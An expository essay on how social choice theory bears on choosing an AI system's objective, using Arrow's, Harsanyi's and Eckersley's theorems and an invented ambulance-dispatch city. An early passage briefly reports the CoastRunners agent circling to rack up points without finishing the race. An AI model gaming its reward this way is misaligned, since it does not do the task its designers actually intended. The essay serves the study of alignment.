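# Agreeing on what an AI system should optimise: stakeholder disagreement and institutions for combining preferences

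## Background: objectives, stakeholders and preferences

The objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what its developers build or train it to achieve. A route planner's objective may be to find the shortest journey, and a chatbot's may be to give the kind of answer that human raters liked best. The people a system affects often disagree about what its objective should be. Two fields deal with this disagreement. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences or judgments into a collective decision. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides alignment into a technical part (how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to encode, if any). Disagreement belongs mainly to the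 normative part, though the form of the objective also matters.

### Three forms of objective

The simplest form of objective is a formula that somebody writes by hand. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A programmer can define that reward directly, as points in a game or minutes saved. The system is then trained to maximise that number, whether or not the result is what the programmer intended. Gabriel cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race. People can seldom write down everything they care about, so in practice the system optimises a proxy. Gabriel warns that the optimum of an almost correct proxy can still be disastrous when judged by the true goal.

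A reward model replaces the formula with a score learned from human judgments. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure for language models. Annotators see a prompt and two candidate responses, and pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a scoring function $r$ whose differences predict them. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ is

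$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred; a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two about 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, subtracting a penalty if it drifts too far from the model they started with. The method is appealing because people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. Its weakness is that it assumes annotators share one underlying judgment, and so treats conflicting choices as noise. When annotators really do disagree, fitting the score combines their preferences, whether or not the developers think of it that way.

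The third form is a specification document, a written statement of how a model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are examples. Developers use such documents to train models and grade their answers. Ordinary language can cover cases that no formula does, but it leaves more to interpretation, since two principles in the same document may conflict. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution raises the problem of combining preferences again, because it is itself the product of people's differing preferences over principles, and somebody must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

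No technique removes the need to choose values. Gabriel points out that even a system that learns from examples of good conduct needs someone to decide whose conduct to show it. He also doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem now and load whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning fits most easily with moral theories that tell an agent to maximise a quantity. Rights are harder to build in, because a right forbids certain treatment of a person even where the total benefit to others would be large. A score may therefore have no obvious place for a stakeholder's complaint that "you may not do this to me", as opposed to "this does me more harm than good".

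### The dispatch example

An invented city of 100 residents is about to have an AI system dispatch its ambulances, and must choose one of three objectives for it. Objective A is to minimise the average response time, objective B is to cap the longest wait, and objective C is to prioritise the districts in the worst health. The residents fall into three groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. The table gives the utility, from 0 to 10, that each resident would get from each objective.

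| Group | Residents | A: shortest average response time | B: cap on the longest wait | C: priority for districts in the worst health | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 40 | 10 | 8 | 4 | A, B, C |
| Outer districts | 35 | 1 | 10 | 6 | B, C, A |
| Poorer districts | 25 | 6 | 2 | 10 | C, A, B |

A dispatcher that minimises the average wait would keep its ambulances near the centre, where calls are most concentrated, and people on the outskirts would wait longer. Capping the longest wait would move ambulances outwards, so waits would increase in the poorer districts, which are close to the centre.

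This example has two levels of ranking. Each objective ranks the possible ways of sending out ambulances, and the residents rank the objectives. When a resident gives B a 10, she is rating the whole pattern of waits that B would produce.

### Preferences, utility and welfare

A person's preferences rank outcomes from better to worse. A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, note that every utility function defines a set of preferences, but some sets of preferences fit no utility function. To fit one, preferences must be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two outcomes (ties are allowed), and transitive, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. These two conditions are enough for a finite list of options. Where outcomes vary by degrees,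 continuity matters as well. Suppose a resident would reject any tax saving that increased waiting time even slightly, and compares taxes only when waiting times are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, and no utility function can represent them.

Ordinal preferences show only the order of the options. For a resident of the centre, scores of 10, 8 and 4 for A, B and C mean the same as scores of 3, 2 and 1. Cardinal preferences also show the relative sizes of the gaps. With the scores 10, 8 and 4, the resident loses twice as much in going from B to C as in going from A to B. Moving the zero or changing the unit doesn't change that ratio.

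Cardinal numbers alone do not allow comparisons between people. Saying that an outer resident would lose more under A than a central resident would under C requires assuming that a point on the scale means the same to both. The dispatch table relies on that assumption. It is a strong one, because a real city would need some way to produce such numbers, and some economists have denied that they could mean anything.

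An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or score for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a mathematical function that assigns a collective decision to every admissible combination of individual inputs. This definition doesn't require fairness, since it covers dictatorship, where one fixed person's vote settles the matter, as well as majority rule. A modest requirement that people often add is the unanimity condition, or Pareto condition, under which the group must rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it.

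A social welfare function is an aggregation rule whose output is a ranking or score of outcomes for the whole group. If $u_i(x)$ stands for the utility of person $i$ under outcome $x$, the two best-known examples are

$$W_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i u_i(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_{\text{min}}(x) = \min_i u_i(x)$$

The utilitarian function on the left adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. The function on the right, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off person. Korinek and Balwit remark that these functions appeal to AI developers because they resemble a utility function, and developers' training methods already maximise a number. They add that a bad welfare function will do social harm even if the intentions behind it are good.

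A stakeholder is anyone affected by what the system does, whether or not they use it or pay for it. This is close to Korinek and Balwit's "everybody who is impacted", and wider than the business sense, which tends to cover a company's workers, shareholders and suppliers. Stakeholders have standing if their preferences count when someone sets the objective, and some stakeholders have none. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. Driving faster helps the occupants but pollutes the air for almost everyone else, and those other people are stakeholders without standing.

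### Two senses of "well-specified"

People who call an objective well-specified may mean that it is formally complete, in that it ranks all the outcomes the system may face. Or they may mean that the people affected have accepted it as the system's objective. An objective can meet either condition without meeting the other.

One person alone can make an objective formally complete. The head of the city's ambulance service could write a formula for C with a weight for every district, and the dispatcher would then have an answer for any combination of calls and vehicles. The formula would be complete even if the 40 residents of the centre objected to every weight. People can also accept an objective that is incomplete. All 100 residents might sign a statement that the service should save lives and treat districts fairly, but the dispatcher would still have no instruction when two calls arrived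 and only one ambulance was free.

Korinek and Balwit draw a similar distinction between direct and social alignment. In direct alignment, a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator. In social alignment, its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In their example, a man named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, discovers that it sharply increases political polarisation, and does not change course. His system achieves the goal he gave it but is not socially aligned. This distinction is close to the one between a complete objective and an accepted one, but the two don't always match. The CoastRunners score was a complete objective, since it ranked every possible run of the game, yet the agent that maximised it did not do what its own makers wanted. Korinek and Balwit also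 allow that a perfectly altruistic operator could in theory achieve social alignment alone, without anyone else having accepted the objective. They warn that the operator would become a dictator after misjudging what society prefers, or if society changed its mind.

The claim to examine is that disagreement still allows a formally complete objective but prevents an accepted one. The first part is hard to dispute, because the head of the ambulance service can write a formula without anyone's consent. Korinek and Balwit give a good argument for the second part. They argue that society's preferences provide instructions only as far as its members agree. People may agree that one option beats two others without agreeing on how to rank those two, which leaves a partial ordering, a ranking with gaps in it. Requiring only near-universal agreement fills some of the gaps, but whatever an operator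 does in the rest is likely to be contentious. In the dispatch city, at least one group prefers the first objective in each pair and at least one prefers the second, so requiring unanimity leaves every pair unranked.

If accepting an objective means preferring it to every alternative, no objective in the table is acceptable to every group, since each group has a different favourite. But people regularly accept decisions they voted against. A resident of the poorer districts might accept B, her last choice, because she thinks the city chose it fairly. A decision has legitimacy when the way it was made gives people who disagree with it a reason to accept it. Gabriel hopes for something similar, that people who keep their different moral beliefs can still agree, each for their own reasons, on principles for a limited subject such as AI. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus.

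Baum argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a designer to find, because the result depends on how individual views are combined, and choosing a method already builds in the designer's own ethical views. People who disagree about ambulances may also disagree about how to vote on the matter. Whether it is any easier to agree on a procedure than on an outcome is therefore an open question, and partly an empirical one.

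### Where the question came from

Economists met the problem first, in welfare economics, which asks whether one state of affairs is better for people than another. In 1932 Lionel Robbins urged economists to separate facts from value judgments, and he classed comparisons between different people's welfare as value judgments. Many economists then tried to do without such comparisons, although Robbins explained much later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, that he had wanted to clarify their status, not to rule them out.

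*A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics* (Bergson, 1938) introduced the social welfare function, which Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) describe as a culmination of the "new" welfare economics. To use it, economists had to state their value judgments openly and then derive the conditions for maximum welfare from them. Paul Samuelson, who developed the idea in 1947, held that economists may properly work out the consequences of values they do not share. Such a function is formally complete and can express a single person's ethics.

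In 1951, Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would derive a group's ordering of options from the orderings of all its members. He used only ordinal preferences because he thought that comparing utilities between people had no meaning. He proved that, with three or more options, no such rule can satisfy all five of a set of plausible-looking conditions. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which relies on richer preferences, supported adding utilities up.

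AI researchers came to the question late. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. When Baum searched the writing on that proposal and on machines that learn ethics from people for discussions of social choice, he found only one, and it was brief. His own article, accepted by a journal in 2017 but not assigned to an issue until 2020, was among the first to address the subject. Mahendra Prasad argued in 2018 that social choice is a necessary tool for alignment because humans have no universal agreement on ethical values. Gabriel quoted him in 2020 but was less confident, writing that social choice processes seem unable to settle the deeper questions about whom to count and how. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) still reported little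 work connecting social choice to modern AI systems. By 2026 there was enough such work for Halpern and colleagues to write a survey.

### The order of the work

Baum lists three decisions that anyone combining people's values must make: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to collect them) and aggregation (how to combine them). Others call measurement elicitation, which means collecting preferences by ranking, rating, voting, writing or discussion. Designers have to make these decisions at the start rather than leave them to the AI, because any process for deciding who counts must already include some people. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

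Other tasks come before and after these three. A useful first step, before collecting preferences on a large scale, is to test whether the preferences already available define a single utility function and, if they do not, what prevents it. The parties then have to decide whether they need to agree on the outcome, the principles behind it or only a procedure. Decisions about standing and elicitation come next, followed by the choice of an aggregation rule. An institution must run the whole process, such as an organisation setting an allocation formula or a company writing the rules for a model. Finally, that institution will have to explain to the losing side why they should accept the result.

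## Testing whether the preferences define one utility function

A designer who already knows roughly what the stakeholders want can check whether their preferences define a single utility function for the system. The check can fail in several ways, which call for different remedies. Majority preferences may be cyclic, so that most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When people score how strongly they prefer each option, the winner may depend on how much weight each person's scores get. People may agree on a plan only because they expect different results from it, and even one person's principles may contradict one another.

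### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

The simplest check is to compare the options two at a time and see which one most people prefer. In the dispatch city, A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. A utility function for the majority would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. This happens even though every resident has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

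A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the council votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, the city gets C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. A dispatcher that changed its objective whenever a majority preferred another one would move from A to C to B and back to A, and would never settle.

Majority voting is only one rule, but by Arrow's theorem no other rule based on rankings can meet all five of his conditions once there are three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in what is now their standard form:

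- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might hold.
- Social ordering: the rule always ranks the options from better to worse, possibly with ties but never in a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: the rule meets the unanimity condition for strict preferences.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

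Majority voting meets all of these except social ordering.

The proof shows that the other conditions concentrate power in one person. A set of people is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. By the unanimity condition, the whole population is decisive. Suppose that the centre and the poorer districts, 65 residents in all, are decisive together. Both prefer A to B, so the group must too. If the group ranks C below A, it sides with the centre against everyone else, because only the centre prefers A to C. Otherwise, because A is above B, the group must rank C above B, and only the poorer districts prefer C to B. Either way, one part of the decisive set prevails over all the other residents on a pair of options. By independence, it must also prevail whenever people divide over that pair in the same way.

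If the centre can impose A over C, it can also impose its ranking on other pairs. Suppose its residents rank B above A and A above C, while everyone else puts A last. Unanimity places B above A, and the centre places A above C, so B must come above C, however the other residents rank those two. Repeating this step makes the centre decisive on every pair. The same argument then splits the centre's 40 residents, and each smaller decisive set after that, until only one resident is left, who is a dictator.

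Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for any rankings people might hold. It does not show that a group ranking is impossible for one particular set of rankings. The head of the ambulance service can still rank the objectives B, C, A and assign numbers to them, but nobody can present that ranking as the output of a general rule that meets all five conditions. A general rule has to violate at least one of the conditions, and dropping any of them has drawbacks.

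One way around this is to stop requiring the rule to handle every combination of rankings. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never cycles if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged along one line, such as from cheap to expensive, and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The median voter's favourite then wins. If there are three options and no ties, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last. In the dispatch city, each objective is some group's last choice, so none can be the middle option and the preferences are not single-peaked. Discussion might change that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and colleagues found evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer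 to being single-peaked. But a designer cannot count on this, and a rule that relies on single-peaked preferences may fail when people change their minds.

Another way around Arrow's theorem is to drop the requirement of a full ranking and require only that the group's strict preferences be transitive, not its ties. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that, if Arrow's other conditions still hold, the only additional rules this allows are oligarchies. The group prefers one option to another whenever every member of the oligarchy does, and never goes against the strict preference of any member. If the oligarchy is the whole city, every resident has a veto, so neither of two objectives beats the other when residents disagree about which is better. If the oligarchy is smaller, the residents outside it can never overrule any member.

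Voting rules that use each option's place in the whole ranking violate independence instead, which leaves them more open to tactical voting. The remaining way to avoid Arrow's result is to use more information than rankings contain, usually by adding up utilities. This requires defending the comparison of utilities between people, which Arrow rejected.

### Adding strength of preference

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for adding people's scores. It uses their preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known chances. A central resident who scores A, B and C at 10, 8 and 4 is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C, because $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 = 8$. Her choices among lotteries therefore show the relative sizes of the gaps between her scores.

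Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the scores weighted by their chances, and that the group does the same. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, give or take a constant:

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i \, u_i(x)$$

If the group also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive. The indifference condition means that the group's score for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages those expected utilities and the group's score in the same proportions, so the group's score must be a linear function of the members' expected utilities.

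The theorem gives the form of the function but not the weights, and in the dispatch city the weights decide the result.

| Weights | A | B | C | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every resident counts equally | 585 | 720 | 620 | B |
| Residents of the poorer districts count double | 735 | 770 | 870 | C |

C overtakes B once each resident of the poorer districts counts for more than 1.5 residents elsewhere, so doubling their weight is more than enough. A wins if each central resident counts for more than about 2.7 of the others. All of these functions are formally complete and satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

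Equal weights are neutral only if the scales already match. Suppose the poorer districts had scored the objectives from 0 to 20, giving 12, 4 and 20 instead of 6, 2 and 10. Their preferences, including those over lotteries, would be the same, so preferences over lotteries cannot show which scale to use. Yet counting everyone equally would now produce the second row of the table.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the scores in Harsanyi's theorem describe how people choose among gambles, and those choices reflect attitudes to risk as well as how well off each outcome would leave someone. Suppose every resident is cautious, so that her score is the square root of her well-being. Total well-being is then the sum of the squared scores, which is 4,935 for A, 6,160 for B and 4,400 for C. B still comes first, but A now beats C, whereas C beat A when the scores themselves were added. On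 this view, Harsanyi proved that a certain kind of group preference can take the form of a sum, but not that society should maximise total well-being.

Some theorists reject this conclusion. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* records that Fleurbaey and Mongin affirmed the utilitarian significance of the theorem in 2016. A defence can start from an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's well-being, and who also accepts Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries. Her sum of well-being and her sum of weighted scores must then rank riskless outcomes in the same order. If the outcomes vary enough, this is possible only when each person's score is a straight-line rescaling of that person's well-being, which rules out the square-root case. This is a good answer for someone who is already a utilitarian about riskless outcomes, but it gives nobody else a reason to become one.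 It also assumes that well-being is comparable between people, which the city would have to establish.

### Agreement that rests on different forecasts

Harsanyi's lotteries have chances that everyone accepts. Real choices usually depend on forecasts, and people disagree about those too. Suppose the city could commit its spare ambulances for a year to whichever of two districts, one central and one outer, records more emergency calls this winter. A central resident puts the chance that her district will record more at 0.9. An outer resident puts it at 0.1. Whoever's district gets the ambulances gains 1 unit of utility, the other loses 1, and running the scheme costs each of them 0.1. Each then expects

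$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) - 0.1 = 0.7$$

and both are in favour. A planner who averages their beliefs and adds their utilities gets a different answer. The gain and the loss cancel out, both costs remain, and the total is −0.2. The averaging hardly matters here, since the total is −0.2 whichever district records more calls. Nor could any shared forecast make both residents support the scheme. She needs the chance to be above 0.55, and he needs it to be below 0.45.

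Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that the problem is general. Suppose a group forms one set of probabilities from its members' probabilities and one set of utilities from their utilities, and then maximises expected utility. No rule of this kind can always respect unanimous preferences without giving some individual dictatorial influence. The winter scheme shows where the pressure comes from. Let $q$ be the group's probability that the central district records more calls, and let $w$ be the central resident's share of the total weight. The group approves the scheme only if

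$$(2q - 1)(2w - 1) > 0.1$$

so it has to lean towards the same person in both its beliefs and its values. An even-handed group, with $q$ and $w$ both at one half, rejects a plan that every member wants.

*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) links the difficulty to Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, in which a central idea is that rational people may reasonably hold different beliefs. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's result no longer holds if both the individuals and an outside observer follow Savage's axioms. When there is some disagreement over beliefs and values, the weak form of the unanimity condition forces the observer to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. No rule can satisfy a stronger form, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent.

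Many theorists responded by giving up the unanimity condition to keep the group's choices consistent. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) offered a more direct reason to give it up, which is that unanimity can be spurious when people share a preference but not their reasons for it. In his example, a poor country with old traditions is deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects an influx of goods and techniques to sweep away the old way of life. The other wants it because it expects a little extra convenience and no threat to the old way of life. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a case for funding the bridge. An observer needs reasons for preferring one option, and can take them only from the people concerned. If those reasons conflict, they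 do not give the observer a reason to support the bridge, though the observer is not bound to reject it either.

Such cases are common. Mongin shows that, in Savage's theory, if two people hold different probabilities and rank at least one pair of consequences in opposite ways, they agree on infinitely many pairs of actions for conflicting reasons. A unanimous survey result about a complex AI policy is therefore weak evidence until someone has asked the respondents what they expect the policy to do.

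Mongin distinguishes preferences from decisions, and his argument is only about preferences. If citizens unanimously elect a president for conflicting reasons, the choice can still be legitimate because they made it. He accepts that conflicting reasons probably cause some trouble for democratic authority too, but not enough to call it into question. So if the two residents had voted for the winter scheme, the vote could bind the city, even though their preferences alone gave a planner no reason to adopt it.

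An obvious repair is to respect unanimity only when people also agree on the relevant probabilities and values. Mongin found that this removes the contradiction, but he did not think it was enough, because even agreement about probabilities can mislead. For example, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Each has drawn white and expects the other to have drawn black, so both answer "odd". The observer can infer that both drew white, since anyone who had drawn black would have answered "even", and that the total is therefore even. The two people would have changed their answers if they had heard each other's. A designer who pools forecasts before people have shared their evidence can therefore get the wrong answer from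 a unanimous panel.

*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes a different fix, a "belief-proof" unanimity condition restricted to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. This condition is equivalent to combining people's beliefs and values separately. If the city regarded any chance from 0.1 to 0.9 as reasonable, the support for the winter scheme would fail the condition, because each resident would oppose the scheme under the other's forecast. Applying the condition still requires someone to decide which forecasts are reasonable.

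### Weights that follow the better forecaster

The opposite course is to take unanimous preferences at face value and give up fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what this requires of a machine that acts for two parties over time. He looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party, by that party's own expectations, without being worse for the other. Such a policy must choose each action to maximise

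$$\sum_i w_i \, P_i(o) \, E_i[u_i \mid o]$$

Here $o$ is everything the machine has observed so far, $P_i(o)$ is the probability that party $i$ had assigned to those observations (taking the machine's own actions as given), and $E_i$ is an expectation under that party's beliefs. The machine judges each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and multiplies the party's starting weight by $P_i(o)$. A party that predicted the observations better therefore gains more influence over both what the machine expects and what it does.

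*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's and she gets the whole cake, while Bob gets it if it is green. Before seeing the cake, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ from this policy, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot with fixed weights cannot give both of them an expected 27, because it will either always split the cake or always favour the same person, depending on the weights. If Alice and Bob shared the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights would never change, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed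 sum.

The robot is in effect settling a bet between Alice and Bob. Whatever the colour of the cake, it produces a total utility of 30, whereas splitting the cake would have produced 40. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because each expects to win, so their agreement is spurious by Mongin's standard. Critch and Russell see the same agreement as an advantage because it makes a shared system more attractive to its owners. They are thinking partly of states that might otherwise build rival AI systems and race to deploy them.

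Which view is right seems to depend on whether the parties can walk away. Two companies negotiating over a joint system may never build it unless each expects to do well by its own judgement, and a planner's view of their combined welfare does not help if there is no deal. Residents of a city cannot easily opt out of its ambulance service, and it would be hard to justify giving a district worse cover because its residents had misjudged the winter. Critch and Russell acknowledge that even among willing partners, the arrangement works only if the losers uphold it once the bets are settled.

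The result also leaves most of the bargaining unresolved. Critch points out that a policy that serves only one party is Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to negotiate the starting weights and what each could get by refusing. His theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If one has evidence the other lacks, they may do better to trade it, perhaps for a larger share of the weight. People who know how the weights will change may also misreport their beliefs and values.

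### Conflicts within one person's principles

Different people's interests are not the only source of trouble. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes AI systems should not have a utility function at all, because no complete ranking of outcomes fits some strong moral intuitions that many people share. He draws on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Gustaf Arrhenius had proved several impossibility theorems there, and Eckersley presents a simple one with four conditions:

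- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose welfare is positive but very low.
- Dominance addition: making everyone in a population better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a small group is well off and a large enough group is badly off, giving everyone the same welfare, at a level between the two, is at least as good.
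- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and the first is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Each principle looks reasonable on its own. Suppose a thousand people with a welfare of 90 are the population that satisfies the quality condition. Dominance addition implies that raising them all to 91 and adding a very large number of people at 1 is no worse. Inequality aversion implies that putting everyone at 2 instead is at least as good, provided the added group is large enough. Egalitarian dominance implies that putting everyone at 3 is better still. This enormous population at 3 is therefore better than the original thousand. But 3 is very low, so the quality condition makes the original thousand at least as good. The ranking is circular, like the city's majority ranking, although a single person can hold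 all four principles.

Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts will appear wherever a system pursues several goods that do not reduce to one another, such as well-being, freedom and fairness. The population theorems apply most directly to systems that influence who will exist, or that weigh the length and quality of lives against fertility, as a tool for allocating medical resources might. They are less relevant to a system that dispatches ambulances. Eckersley considers Arrow's theorem less of a threat to AI because it depends on conditions that may not apply to AI systems. He wrongly includes among these the need to stop people gaining by misreporting their preferences. Strategic voting played no part in Arrow's presentation of the theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

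Learning the objective from people does not remove the conflict. A learned model that scores every outcome also ranks them all, so it must break at least one of the conditions. The people who supply the training judgments will also run into the conflict as they compare pairs of outcomes. Setting an exchange rate between the competing goods does not help either, since the result is still a complete ranking. Some philosophers reject one of the conditions. Eckersley replies that building such a choice into a machine would be irresponsible while there is so little agreement on which condition to reject.

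Eckersley proposes instead that the objective should be uncertain, and describes two ways to do this, one of which is a partial ordering of outcomes. He proves that leaving a single comparison open never breaks a cycle, because the remaining comparisons fill the gap by transitivity. In the majority cycle, if the city refuses to rank C against A but keeps A over B and B over C, it has still ranked A over C, so it must leave at least two comparisons open. Keeping only its clearest majority, 75 to 25 for B over C, would eliminate C and leave A and B unranked.

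The other way is to give each comparison a probability, so that the system might be 70% confident that one outcome is better than another. Eckersley shows that in a cycle of $n$ conditions, at least one condition has a chance of $1/n$ or more of being violated. Any complete ranking must violate at least one of the conditions, so their chances of being violated add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below $1/n$. With the four conditions above, at least one has a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

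A system with an uncertain objective still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, treating the unranked options as equal, and doing research to break the tie, and he admits that none of these is ideal. A system that advises a hospital committee can hand back a hard case, but a dispatcher with two calls and one ambulance can't, because waiting is also a decision about who gets help. A system that uses probabilities can take the action most likely to be best and ask for supervision when that action's lead is small, but someone must decide what counts as small and provide the supervisor.

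The probabilities also fit moral doubt, such as a philosopher's 70% confidence in a principle, better than they fit disagreement between people. In the dispatch city, 65 residents prefer A to B and 35 prefer B to A, and none of them is in doubt. Recording this as 65% confidence that A is better would treat a conflict of interests as a lack of knowledge. Moving to incomplete preferences does not end the impossibility results either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a counterpart of the unanimity condition for such preferences is incompatible with respecting people's tastes, even if everyone uses the same set of possible probabilities.

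Eckersley's case is strongest as an argument about authority. Under his theorems, a developer can still write a complete objective by choosing a condition to break, but every such objective will conflict with a principle that many people hold, and the developer will have chosen which principle.

### What disagreement rules out

The city can still give its dispatcher a utility function. If it counts every resident equally and uses the scores in the table, it gets B. But because the residents disagree, their preferences don't determine that function. Their rankings alone produce a cycle, and their scores lead to B only if someone first decides that the scores are on the same scale and that everyone counts equally. Where an objective's effects are uncertain, someone also has to decide whose forecasts to use.

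More information can settle disputes about some of these decisions but not others. People who disagree about next winter's calls can share their evidence, run a trial or wait until spring. Call records can't show whether a resident of the poorer districts should count as one person or two. A lack of disagreement doesn't make an objective acceptable either. If 60 of the 100 residents had identical rankings, majority voting would produce a consistent utility function, but the other 40 could lose every vote.

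Stakeholders who disagree about the objective may still agree on other things. The centre and the poorer districts may never agree on how much each resident should count, but they might accept a common principle for deciding this, or a body with the authority to decide.

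## Deciding what has to be agreed: outcomes, principles or a procedure

It helps a city or a company to know what kind of agreement it is looking for before it collects preferences. The residents of the dispatch city might agree on any of seven things.

| What people agree on | Example in the dispatch city |
|---|---|
| The ranking of outcomes | Everyone puts B first |
| What they would want if better informed | Everyone would put B first after studying a year of call records |
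| Norms for the role a system plays | A dispatcher never asks how much tax a caller pays |
| Principles, held for different reasons | No district waits more than 20 minutes |
| Particular rulings, without a shared principle | The last free ambulance goes to a heart attack before a broken wrist |
| Fair treatment of competing claims | The city gives every district that loses out a reason it could accept |
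| A procedure that fills gaps later | A review panel decides cases that the rules do not cover |

The entries lower in the table generally require less agreement about ambulances, but they leave more for somebody to decide later.

### Agreement on outcomes, now or after reflection

A shared ranking of outcomes would be the most useful, because the system could follow it without anyone having to combine conflicting preferences. It is also the hardest to get, because people would have to agree on every trade-off the system might face. In the city, there is no pair of objectives that all three groups rank the same way. All three would still reject some plans, such as one that left half the ambulances in the garage. Gabriel expects that people who chose rules for AI without knowing their own place in society would likewise rule out actions that benefit nobody. Shared rankings can exclude some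 plans, but they are rarely enough to choose between reasonable ones.

Better information might bring the rankings closer together. In his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky takes this idea further by also imagining that people "had grown up farther together". Applying it requires a way to work out wishes that nobody has had yet, and a standard for telling an improved wish from one that has merely changed.

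Gabriel's doubts about the simpler idea of informed preferences apply here too. A designer has to correct the preferences people show, so observing them is not enough. People who are fully informed and reason well can still want to harm others. Some philosophers think that a fully rational person would also give up worthless goals, such as spending her life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals are worthless. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that values also change through drift, choice and sometimes oppressive or addictive surroundings. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information cannot show which to follow.

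Yudkowsky answered that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes converge. If the extrapolation were correct, this would stop one group from imposing its ideals on others, but it might leave the AI with little to act on. A central resident who had studied every call record would still live in the centre, so her wishes might still conflict with those of residents elsewhere. She also couldn't check a claim that a wiser version of herself would accept B. The city can avoid the problem of unverifiable claims by publishing the records, letting residents discuss them and asking again, so that people revise their own preferences.

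### The case against humanity's aggregate preferences

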